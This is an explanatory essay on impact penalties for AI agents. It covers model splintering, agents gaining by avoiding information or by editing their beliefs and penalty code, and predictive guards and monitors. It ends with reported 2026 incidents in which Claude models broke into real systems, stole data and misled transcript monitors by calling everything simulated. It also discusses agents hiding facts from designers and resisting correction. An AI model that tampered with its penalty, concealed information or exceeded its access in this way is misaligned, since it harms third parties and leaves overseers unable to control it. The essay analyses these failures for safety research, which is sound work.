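Besides changing what the agent predicts or what it can do, a refinement can change the concepts designers used to define the penalty. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed "twenty billion questions" with Levinstein, calls this problem model splintering, which happens when concepts that work well in one model break down in the next.

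In Armstrong's account, a model consists of a set of features, the situations in which it is valid, and the probabilities that connect the features. A refined model covers at least the same situations and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. For example, the ideal gas law treats a liter of nitrogen and a liter of oxygen alike, while the more accurate van der Waals equations distinguish them.

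The agent then has to translate any goal that used the old features. A valid translation agrees with the old goal in every situation the old model covered. The goal splinters if several natural translations pass this test but disagree in new situations. Armstrong's example is a machine that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. Its reward for counting red objects could become a reward for counting cubes, and the change would go unnoticed until a red egg appeared. New features cause no trouble as long as every red object is still a cube.

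An auxiliary goal can splinter too. Suppose people valued every vase in the rooms where the robot trained, and the robot later learns to tell originals from cheap copies. "Keep the vase intact" could now cover every vase or only those that people value. If the vase on the shelf is a copy, the penalty for the shortcut is 4 under the broad reading and 0 under the narrow one. The robot predicts the same 0.4 chance of breakage under either reading, so more accurate forecasts won't determine which one to use.

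A version of this problem arises in relative reachability just from counting states. Suppose a model has two states, vase intact and vase broken. Breaking the vase makes one of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 without discounting. Now suppose an improved model distinguishes nine arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can move the pieces from any arrangement to any other. Breaking the vase then makes only one state in ten unreachable, and the penalty falls to 0.1. Jensen's inequality doesn't prevent this, because the refinement changes the weights.

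Naiff and Goel want an agent's measure of impact to stay in line with human intuition as the agent learns. But people's judgments of impact also change with their beliefs. In Naiff and Goel's example, someone who loses their faith no longer sees private blasphemy as a serious act. Designers therefore can't test every refinement of the agent's model by whether it preserves the old judgments, because some of those may have rested on a mistake.

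Armstrong later used AUP itself as an example of splintering. An agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals is ordinarily a good guide to its power and side effects, but in unusual situations it can stop being one, even if every auxiliary goal still has a clear meaning. For example, a new strategy might give the agent control over people while leaving the attainable values almost unchanged.

He recommends that an agent become more conservative, or ask people for guidance, when its goals splinter. To notice the problem, it should compare its current model with the one from training, not just with the last version. Suppose the sorting machine first meets a wider range of objects while it can still see only color, so it settles on counting red objects. If it later learns to see shape and compares its model only with the last version, it has no reason to consider counting cubes. If it goes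 back to the training data, it finds that counting cubes would have fitted just as well.

Designers could also define the penalty over features that stay the same as the agent's model improves, such as sensor readings. A thermometer's reading has the same meaning in a simple model as in a sophisticated one. But designers would choose a reading because it indicates something they care about, and the agent may discover ways to change one without the other.

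### Training and deployment

During training, designers can respond to these changes by retuning the penalty weight, λ. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which the agent finds a policy and the designers then correct its objective. They loosely interpret λ as the designers' view of how badly they may have specified the task reward. On that reading, designers have no reason to want a stronger penalty just because the agent's model improves. But if the improved model doubles the penalties, the effect is the same as doubling λ.

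Experiments in SafeLife give some idea of how sensitive an agent can be to such a change. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, λ normally ended at 0.1. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at still higher final values it stopped moving. Multiplying all the penalties by ten would be the same as raising λ from 0.1 to 1.

Work on language models offers two examples of retuning during training, though neither uses an impact penalty. In *RLNVR* (2025), penalties for faults such as repetition added up to more than the typical reward of 0.1 to 0.8. The model learned to echo its prompts and other familiar text, which was the safest way to avoid penalties. The researchers then cut the penalties by 60–75%, lowering the largest possible total from 2.8 to 0.85. That total still exceeds the paper's own limit of half the typical reward.

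The other example changes the list of penalties as well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing over 200 steps. At step 62, for example, the method added a penalty for unprompted commentary on style. It also dropped some penalties and later restored them. This kind of revision depends on observing a fault in the model's output and correcting it before it does much harm.

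Designers may not have much room for trial and error when setting the weight of an impact penalty. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that designers want to prevent highly impactful actions at every point in training, partly because the model starts out unaligned. If the weight is too low at one stage of training, raising it at the next may be too late.

After deployment, designers usually can't retune the weight each time the agent learns something, although Overman and Bayati's method adjusts its weight while the system runs. Turner planned to start with a very small budget N, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the agent became useful. He acknowledged that nobody knows which new plans a larger budget will allow until they try it. Learning creates the same uncertainty even when N stays fixed, because a more capable agent finds plans that achieve more within the same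 budget. Turner expected an agent with vastly more computing power to make several times as many paperclips for the same measured impact.

Naiff and Goel add that the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be unstable. People can also misjudge whether an agent is still within that range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

### Freezing, retuning and saving old versions

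Designers can freeze the model that computes the penalty, let it improve and retune the penalty's weight, or keep old versions and use the highest penalty any of them gives. Suppose the vase robot has saved three versions of its model. Version 1 is the model at deployment. In version 2, the robot has learned that its footsteps shake the shelf. In version 3, it has learned that the shelf has a raised edge and that a draught from the side door would lift the vase over it. The table gives each version's estimate of the chance that the vase breaks.

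| Route | Task reward | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Side door | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 0.5, the three remedies lead to three different choices:

- If the designers froze version 1, the side door has the highest net reward, 0.95, and the robot very probably breaks the vase.
- If the robot uses only version 3, it takes the shortcut for a net reward of 1.
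- If it uses the highest penalty from any version, the shortcut is worth −1 and the side door −3.55, so it takes the detour.

The latest version gives the best result if it is correct. But if the raised edge is too low to hold the vase and version 2 was right about the shortcut, the robot breaks the vase four times in ten. Using the highest penalty across versions protects against that mistake, but the robot can then never benefit from learning that something is harmless, because an old version will always predict harm.

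Retuning λ can't reproduce these differences, because changing λ scales every penalty by the same factor. Suppose finer predictions have made the agent too cautious about levers and switches, so the designers cut λ from 0.5 to 0.1. The cut also raises the value of a shortcut with a 10% chance of breaking the vase from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent now prefers the shortcut to the detour, so the penalty no longer protects the vase.

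Taking the highest penalty across saved versions of a model is less reliable than taking the highest impact rating from a group of people. The versions share much of the same training, so they may all miss the same harm. Adding a version can never lower the highest penalty, so false alarms accumulate and the agent may eventually do nothing. Older versions may also be unable to represent a new plan.

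Designers who combine saved versions with the impact unit can avoid inflating the penalty by dividing each version's penalty by its own unit and then taking the highest ratio. In the earlier example, the old model gave a penalty of 5 and a unit of 1, while the new one gave 10 and 2. Both ratios are 5, but dividing the highest penalty by the smallest unit would give 10. Designers could also delete a saved version that they know to be faulty. They couldn't do the same with Turner's running minimum, because it doesn't record which model produced the estimate.

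Armstrong and Levinstein's paper contains a formula that deals with one kind of drift in advance. It uses a set of utility functions, 𝒰, and a large set of possible facts, F:

R = max over u in 𝒰 and S in F of | E(u | S, X) − E(u | S, ¬X) |

Here X is again the event that the AI is on, and S is any collection of facts from F. The formula computes the impact the AI would have if the facts in S were true, and takes the maximum over every S. If F includes both possible wirings of the greenhouse lever, the penalty for an AI that will pull it is 10 before the AI knows which wiring is correct. More generally, learning a fact in F can't raise the penalty, because the maximum already covers every collection that contains it.

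The formula's accuracy depends on its list of facts, which can't include any fact that requires a concept the AI doesn't have yet. A very long list can make the formula overstate impact. If it included a capricious voter's taste for apricots and the exact state of a tied election, the AI's breakfast would count as a high-impact act, even though nobody could have known those facts beforehand.

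## Whether an agent gains by staying ignorant or altering its model

In the greenhouse example, studying the wiring raised the robot's penalty for pulling the lever from 0 to 10. A robot that can foresee this has a reason not to study the wiring. It could also study the wiring and then get rid of the forecast that raised the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise a version of this worry when they ask what would happen if an AI rewrote P′, the probability estimator it uses to calculate its penalty. One answer is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They don't find this fully reassuring, because bad programming could undo it. If the code defines P′ as the output of a particular box, the AI can open the box and change the output. It might also leave P′ alone and change how inputs are processed before they reach P′.

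Naiff and Goel think an agent has even more to gain from corrupting its world model than from corrupting its reward signal. An agent that fakes its reward gets only a high number, but one that fakes its impact estimates can pursue its goals in the real world without restraint. This argument is strongest for an agent that treats the penalty as an external restriction. It is weaker if low impact is one of the agent's own goals, because a false estimate doesn't reduce the agent's actual impact.

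An agent could lower its computed penalty by avoiding evidence, changing its beliefs, or changing the code that computes the penalty. None of these makes the action safer, and a fix for one may not work for the others.

### Declining to look

The robot has one chance to pull the lever. As before, pulling it earns 1, λ is 0.5, and the lever is equally likely to raise the plants' value from 10 to 20 or lower it to 0.

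If the robot doesn't look at the wiring, the penalty is 0 and pulling the lever nets 1. If it looks, the penalty is 10 whatever it finds. Pulling the lever would then net −4, so the robot does nothing and gets 0. If its score depends on the beliefs it will hold when it reaches the lever, it does better by not looking.

The cause is the convexity that makes finer predictions raise the average penalty. Dynamic consistency doesn't help, because the robot can foresee the higher penalty and plan from the start to avoid it. In effect, the robot lowers its penalty by predicting less, which Lindner and colleagues advise designers not to do.

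AUP can also penalize the robot for studying the wiring. Studying it first lets the robot pull the lever only when that would water the plants, which raises the attainable value of the plant goal from 10 to 15. AUP counts this gain of 5 as impact if the robot couldn't have studied the wiring later.

An agent has an incentive to stay ignorant only when possible gains and losses at least partly cancel. The vase can only lose value, and in that case the robot earned more when it could tell a firm shelf from a loose one.

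### Averaging the size of the change

Let d be the loss in the goal's value, which is negative for a gain. The penalty in the lever example is the size of the average change, | E[d] |. Designers could use the average size of the change instead:

penalty = E[ |d| ]

For the lever, this is 10 both before and after the robot looks, so the robot leaves the lever alone either way. Designers can make the same change to a penalty that counts only losses. The table shows the best average score the robot can get under each rule.

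| Penalty | Without looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the average change | 1 | 0 |
| Average change, if it is a loss | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average size of the change | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the losses alone | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the last rule, the robot gains by looking. If it doesn't look, it expects a penalty of 5 for pulling the lever, which would net −1.5, so it does nothing. If it looks, it can pull the lever in the half of cases where this waters the plants.

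Under the last two rules, the penalty is an ordinary average over the possibilities, so the robot's total score is too. An agent that maximizes such an average never expects to lose by getting free information, because it can always ignore the information and act as it would have anyway.

Naiff and Goel's version of "twenty billion questions" has this form. It takes the largest difference between the actual and baseline values of any tracked feature, then averages that difference over the possible situations. Armstrong and Levinstein's original version compares probabilities instead.

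Averaging the sizes of changes penalizes the agent for mere chance. Suppose Alice's victory in the close election is worth 10 to an auxiliary goal, and she has an even chance of winning. The AI's breakfast changes the winner in half of the possible cases but leaves her chance at 0.5. Rigging the election so that she always wins also changes the winner in half of the cases, so the average change is 5 for both actions.

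| Act | Size of the average change | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Making breakfast | 0 | 5 |
| Rigging the election | 5 | 5 |

The remedy therefore removes the distinction between accidental and deliberate effects that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to preserve. An agent with this penalty might also do nothing, since almost every action has chaotic effects.

One compromise is to average impact sizes only over questions the agent could settle. That would include how the lever is wired but exclude how a breakfast will sway a tied election, which nobody could find out. Designers would then have to decide how much effort the agent should spend on each question. Reading a label on the lever is clearly reasonable, but taking the greenhouse apart may not be.

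### Changing beliefs or code

Suppose the robot has looked at the wiring and knows that the lever drains the tank. It could overwrite this forecast with a belief that the lever isn't connected to anything, or edit the penalty code so that the result is always zero. Averaging sizes doesn't help here, because the average would use the false beliefs or the edited code.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. An agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

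They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a modification would change its later behavior and judges the resulting future by its current utility function. A chess agent that does both foresees that the bug would make it stop playing good chess, which its current utility function rates poorly.

For an impact penalty, designers can likewise use either of two scoring rules:

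- With later-model scoring, the model and code in place when the agent acts determine the penalty.
- With present-model scoring, the model and code in place when the agent makes its plan determine the penalty.

Suppose the robot plans to erase its forecast and then pull the lever. If the penalty is calculated with the model the robot will have after the erasure, the penalty is 0 and the plan nets 1. If it is calculated with the robot's present model, the robot still predicts that the tank will drain, so the plan nets −4. The same calculation applies to a plan to edit the penalty code.

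In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proves that an agent choosing its future program by its present standards will never switch to a different program. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement.

The agent's predictions could still improve. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its current model to look ahead and recognize a more accurate one. It has to check which model best fits its past observations. Designers could therefore let a separate procedure fit the model to the agent's history, so that improving the model is never an action the agent chooses. However, the agent would still choose which observations to make, so it could avoid gathering information.

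### Foreseeing or ignoring later choices

The 2016 result covers changes to an agent's policy or utility function, but not to its beliefs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to predictive models. It uses causal diagrams to identify when an agent can raise its reward by tampering with the process that produces the reward.

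They distinguish two kinds of agent that use present-model scoring. One foresees that its later choices will depend on its later model, so it may try to protect its present model. The other plans as if its present model would guide all its later choices, whether or not it will, so it has no incentive to influence its later model. The second conclusion holds only if the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other programs read the agent's forecasts, for example, the agent might change the forecasts to influence those programs.

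For both kinds of agent, the table shows what the robot in the lever example expects to gain or lose compared with looking at the wiring and leaving its beliefs and code intact.

| Act | Later-model scoring | Present-model scoring, change foreseen | Present-model scoring, change ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to look | Gains 1 | Gains 1 | No difference |
| Changing beliefs | Gains 1 | Loses 4 | No difference |
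| Changing the penalty code | Gains 1 | Loses 4 | No difference |

Present-model scoring removes the incentive to change beliefs or code, but it doesn't always remove the incentive to avoid looking. Before the robot looks, it believes that pulling the lever carries no penalty. If it looks, it will refuse to pull the lever, which by its present beliefs only loses a reward of 1. A robot that foresees this therefore doesn't look.

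A robot that ignores the change expects to pull the lever either way. It looks if it has any other reason to, and then leaves the lever alone. This is good behavior, but even a slight disincentive to look would prevent it. Designers could instead hold the robot to its original beliefs permanently, but it would then pull the lever even after learning that this drains the tank.

The theorems on self-modification don't address this problem, because ordinary learning doesn't count as a modification. Everitt and colleagues treat an agent that learns from experience as following the same policy even as its choices change. Designers could remove the incentive in all three cases by combining present-model scoring with an average over the sizes of possible changes, but they would have to accept the extra penalties for chance.

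Learning by trial and error usually amounts to later-model scoring, because each step's reward includes the penalty the code computes at that step. If the agent keeps receiving large penalties after it looks at the wiring, training will discourage it from looking, even if it never plans to stay ignorant.

### Why Hibbard's agents keep looking

Hibbard designed his agents to avoid self-delusion, in which an agent manipulates its own observations to get a higher score. He based their utility on their learned model of the world instead of their raw observations.

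In his first example, three hidden variables follow a repeating pattern with occasional random changes. The agent can observe two of them and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations with any values, but it doesn't, because it would lose track of the pattern and guess less accurately. In the second example, the agent must predict a variable that sometimes changes at random. It earns an average of 0.875 per step if it keeps observing and 0.5 if it deludes itself.

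These agents value observation because they earn more when their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. The robot at the lever has the opposite incentive, because its penalty is 0 when it gives the two wirings equal probability and 10 when it is certain of either. Basing a score on the agent's model therefore encourages accurate beliefs in Hibbard's examples but discourages them here.

Hibbard's argument also has limits. He demonstrates it with examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

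### What present-model scoring leaves open

Present-model scoring works only if the code defines the penalty in terms of effects on the world. If the code instead defines the penalty as the number displayed on a box, the robot's present model correctly predicts that the box will display zero after the robot tampers with it, so the plan to tamper nets 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly points out that some utility functions depend on the state of the world but still assign the highest utility to states in which the agent has deluded itself.

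An agent that protects its present model may also resist legitimate corrections. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. If it passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores the possibility doesn't avoid the user, is corrected, and goes on to collect diamonds.

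Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The same trade-off applies to an impact penalty. Suppose the greenhouse robot can save time by deleting its records of the wiring. If it ignores how this would affect its later choices, it has no reason to keep the records. If it foresees the effect, it keeps them, but it may also stop an engineer from installing a better model.

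Even an update that isn't meant to evade the penalty can distort it if the penalty code misreads the new model. For example, a model might store a 90% probability of harm and a 10% probability of no harm as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model stores them in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). Code written for the old order would then read the probability of harm as 10%.

An agent can also lower its penalty by limiting its own abilities. Armstrong describes a robot whose auxiliary goal is to press a red button. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from seven steps away to three raises the goal's value from about 0.48 to 0.73, and AUP penalizes the gain. The robot could first disable some of its movements, so that it still needs seven steps to reach the button even after moving closer. Its present model correctly predicts that the value will stay the same, so present-model scoring doesn't discourage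 disabling them.

An agent's model can be inaccurate even after the incentive to tamper with it is removed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a learned model is always an approximation, and that its errors carry over into any utility function based on it.

### Designer-supplied models and idealized predictors

When the designers supply a full simulator, the robot's own beliefs don't affect the penalty. If the simulator treats the two wirings as equally likely, pulling the lever nets 1 whether or not the robot looks. If it contains the correct wiring, pulling the lever nets −4 either way. The robot gains nothing from ignorance or false beliefs, but in the first case it may pull the lever even when it knows that this will drain the tank.

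This advantage disappears if the designers supply only a list of variables or a classifier and rely on the agent's forecasts. An agent can also tamper with the designers' code, as the coding agent did when it edited its simulator.

If people update the model, an agent may gain by keeping them ignorant. In the side door example, the robot earned 0.95 because the designers' model left out moving air. If it tells them about the draught and they correct the model, the robot takes the detour and earns 0.8. With later-model scoring, it gains 0.15 per trip by not mentioning the draught.

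With an idealized predictor, an agent gains nothing by staying ignorant of what the predictor's evidence already shows. In the valve example, the robot's action changed the idealized estimate by 0.4 because diagrams on file showed what the valve did. The robot receives the same penalty whether or not it reads the diagrams.

But Armstrong and Levinstein fix the predictor's evidence before the AI starts. Suppose there are no diagrams, and the robot, once switched on, learns what the valve does only by opening a pipe. If it turns the valve regardless of what it finds, the predictor still gives a 0.5 chance that the tank will be full, the same as if the robot were off, so the penalty is zero even if the robot knows it is draining the tank.

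If the robot turns the valve only when doing so fills the tank, the predictor can model that policy without information about the wiring. The chance of a full tank becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the penalty is 0.2. The measure can therefore detect selective use of new knowledge, but not harm that the robot knowingly causes while following a fixed plan.

The AI also has to use P′ to estimate the idealized predictor's conclusions. If it can change P′, it can change those estimates, so an idealized standard doesn't prevent tampering.

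### The lack of experiments

No known experiment tests whether an agent with an impact penalty avoids information, changes its beliefs or edits its penalty code. Krakovna and colleagues tested for other faults, such as interference and offsetting. The agents in the gridworlds used for relative reachability and AUP had no wiring diagram to ignore and no access to their own code.

The work on reward tampering is also mostly theoretical. Everitt and colleagues derive what ideal agents would do. They call practical algorithms and experiments an important next step, and leave side effects for future work. Naiff and Goel found little research on how agents might corrupt their world models to lower an impact penalty.

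A basic test could use a gridworld version of the greenhouse, with a lever and an optional wiring diagram. Researchers could train agents under each penalty and count how often they read the diagram. If the analysis above is right, agents penalized for the size of the average change should learn to avoid the diagram, while agents penalized for the average of the losses alone should learn to read it.

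## Whose predictions are used for today's language-model agents

Developers seldom train language-model agents with an explicit impact penalty. But these agents run commands, edit files and submit forms on real computers, so something still has to predict what their actions will do. Work from 2025 and 2026 uses three methods. An agent can use its own model to simulate an action before taking it. A separate guard model can predict the consequences and block the action. Developers can also run the agent in an emulated environment beforehand to see what it does. People supply both the guard model and the model of the environment, although a guard built on a language model is much harder to inspect than a hand-written simulator.

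### Agents that simulate before acting

Agents that operate computers have good reason to simulate their actions first, because many are hard or impossible to undo. In *R-WoM* (2025), the agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts a few steps ahead for each, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If that reward measures only progress on the task, a predicted side effect such as a deleted backup doesn't count against the action.

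In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training raised a model's accuracy at predicting the results of actions in command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one example, the trained model correctly predicted that a change to a mail server's routing would fail because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing. That prediction was about whether a plan would work, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate harmful effects from harmless ones.

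Agents also have to use the forecasts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine vision-language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks included pushing boxes and moving objects with a robot arm. Across these tasks and a set of visual puzzles, some models ran a simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. Models misused about 15% of the predictions, and performance sometimes fell by up to 5%. Within the GPT series, the larger models used the simulator less often. Some of the models were old, but newer agents can use predictions just as rarely. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, GPT-5.6-Terra used an optional predictor in 25% of its digital workflow tasks and none of its household tasks.

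Forecasting the baseline is difficult too. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models misjudge the effects of actions nobody took, and that their errors build up over long simulations. In one test, an agent played the board game Diplomacy against six other players. A language model predicted the board after each of several candidate moves, and the agent chose the move with the best predicted result. The predictions helped when the other players' upcoming moves were known, but hardly at all when they weren't. The baseline for an agent working among people is hard to forecast for the same reason, since it depends on what those people would do.

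### Guards that predict and block

Some guards judge only the present situation. The one in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the current screen state and a proposed action, and either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. A predictive guard considers an action's later effects. *SafePred* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up log files, which looks reasonable at the time but leaves later auditors with nothing to trace.

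*Predictive Safety Guardrails* tested how much such forecasts help. Four agents each worked without a predictor, with an optional one, and with a guard that could block actions and request a revision. The table gives their scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows.

| Agent | Safety, no predictor | Safety, optional predictor | Safety, blocking guard | Task completion, no predictor | Task completion, blocking guard |
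|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four agents here. But in IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, it raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe only for Gemini, from 20% to 33%. GLM's share fell from 28% to 21%. Using the blocking guard took about six times as many tokens per workflow task as using no guard, and about three times as many per household task.

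The researchers then tested seven prediction models on recorded runs, asking about actions up to six steps ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks. A model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous actions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A guard that flags 40 actions, 20 of them correctly, is 95% accurate, although half its warnings are false alarms and it misses 30 of the 50 risks. A guard that never flags anything is also 95% accurate. For several models, the share of risks they caught dropped after the first step, which is a serious weakness because the main reason for building a predictive guard is to catch delayed harm.

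Another experiment changed the feedback the guard gave Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the guard's explanations with unrelated text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. The researchers take this as a sign that agents don't depend on a forecast's content. However, the guard kept its original verdicts, so it could still block risky actions. When the researchers reversed the verdicts as well, safety was 90.1 but task completion fell to 13.7. The reversed guard probably blocked mostly harmless actions, so the agent did too little to break many rules.

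Correct forecasts didn't solve the problem either. When the guard ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported the real result, safety was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. An action can be safe by itself and still lead to a violation several steps later.

Qwen's safety score rose by 8.3 points with Qwen itself as the predictor, but by only 2.7 with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using a predictor with different blind spots from the agent's therefore brought no visible benefit. These comparisons don't settle whether a weak predictor can judge a much stronger agent, and the best evidence on that comes from a set of real incidents.

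### Emulated environments and the 2026 incidents

Developers can let an agent do things in an emulated environment that would be unacceptable elsewhere, but only if the environment is sealed so that the agent can't damage anything real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

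All four cases occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.
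- An internal research model lost contact with its target when the target shut down on schedule. It then attacked neighboring systems, gained access to one, and stopped when it recognized a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It later broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

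Anthropic studied the first three cases in depth. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test this reading, researchers showed each result from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which labeled 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and labeled 31% of its evidence as real. A separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, labeled 66% of it as real.

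The models' estimates also changed as they committed to a plan. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. A revision of that size can determine whether an impact penalty stops a plan. Suppose solving the exercise is worth 1, harming a real company has an impact of 60, and λ is 0.5. At 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.05 × 60 = 1.5, so the plan is worth −0.5. At 2%, the penalty is 0.6 and the plan is worth 0.4, so the penalty would no longer stop it, even though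 the question changed nothing about the target.

### What each reference model would have predicted

The table applies the three reference models to the cases Anthropic studied in depth. The idealized predictor here has all the evidence the agent collected during its run.

| Case | Agent's own stated predictions | Designers' model | Idealized predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Effects only inside a simulation | No outside effects | Probable harm to real systems |
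| Research model | Effects only inside a simulation, until it recognized a real company | No outside effects | Probable harm to real systems |
| Opus 4.7 | Effects on a real company, supposedly with permission | No outside effects | Effects on a real company, without permission |

The designers wrongly modeled the environment as sealed, and this one error affected every prediction. Their model left out the real internet, much as the vase robot's simulator left out moving air, so any harm the agent did on the internet would have carried no penalty. The designers also wrongly assumed that the agent could always stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task and couldn't.

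The agent's own model was not an independent check, partly because the designers had passed their mistake on to it. The instructions told Mythos 5 and the research model that they had no internet access, and both interpreted new evidence on that assumption. Taking the higher of the agent's and the designers' estimates would not have helped in these two cases, because both estimates were close to zero.

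It is also unclear which predictions count as the agent's own. Anthropic's first account, from July 2026, covered three of the incidents and attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment withdrew that explanation because it relied on the models' statements to infer their beliefs. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs of a real environment in Mythos 5's activity at 44 of the 234 actions where it called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. But if a model's internal estimate of its impact differs from its stated one, a penalty based on the stated estimate could be far too low.

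An idealized predictor would probably have foreseen the harm from the evidence in the run. The separate copies of each model are a rough stand-in for this predictor, since they saw the same results but had no plan to defend. However, they judged each result alone, while an idealized predictor would have to weigh all the results together, including some that did suggest a simulation. The predictor wouldn't have needed to be certain that the target was real, because the harm is so large that a 4% chance is enough to make the plan's net reward negative in the calculation above.

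The answer may change if designers fix the predictor's evidence before the AI starts, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. If that evidence included the network settings, an idealized predictor could have found the open connection. If it included only the instructions, the predictor's forecast would probably have matched the designers'.

The misconfiguration doesn't explain everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately gave it internet access.

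### Guards that read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them, used in Anthropic's coding product, assesses each proposed action before it runs. This monitor would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. It is instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises, and the research model's attack looked much like one of those activities. When blocked, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

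Another monitor, designed to review transcripts afterwards, uses Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and probably weaker model than Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. So a probably weaker model could recognize the agent's harmful actions once the agent's explanation of them was removed.

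Hiding the reasoning doesn't always work, however. With the research model, the same monitor detected the incident only because the agent eventually wrote that it had caused harm. The actions and results alone didn't trigger a flag. Developers could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and use the more serious verdict, though this would cause more false alarms.

False alarms are already a problem for stricter guards. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped all three runs almost immediately because the instructions described an attack. They would also have stopped a properly sealed exercise, which is why developers turn them off for such tests.

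### What emulated tests miss

After the incidents, Anthropic built emulated versions of the exercise with no permitted solution. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior.

These figures are hard to interpret as forecasts of real behavior. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. An agent that correctly predicts that its actions will harm no one may behave differently when there are real victims. But it may behave just as badly if it mistakes a real environment for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

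Anthropic's tests before release had missed this behavior. None of them had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Training in emulated environments may have contributed. Many training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so a model can learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by claiming that nothing was real, though the rate of these excuses fell during training. Anthropic found no single cause for the bias toward assuming a simulation.

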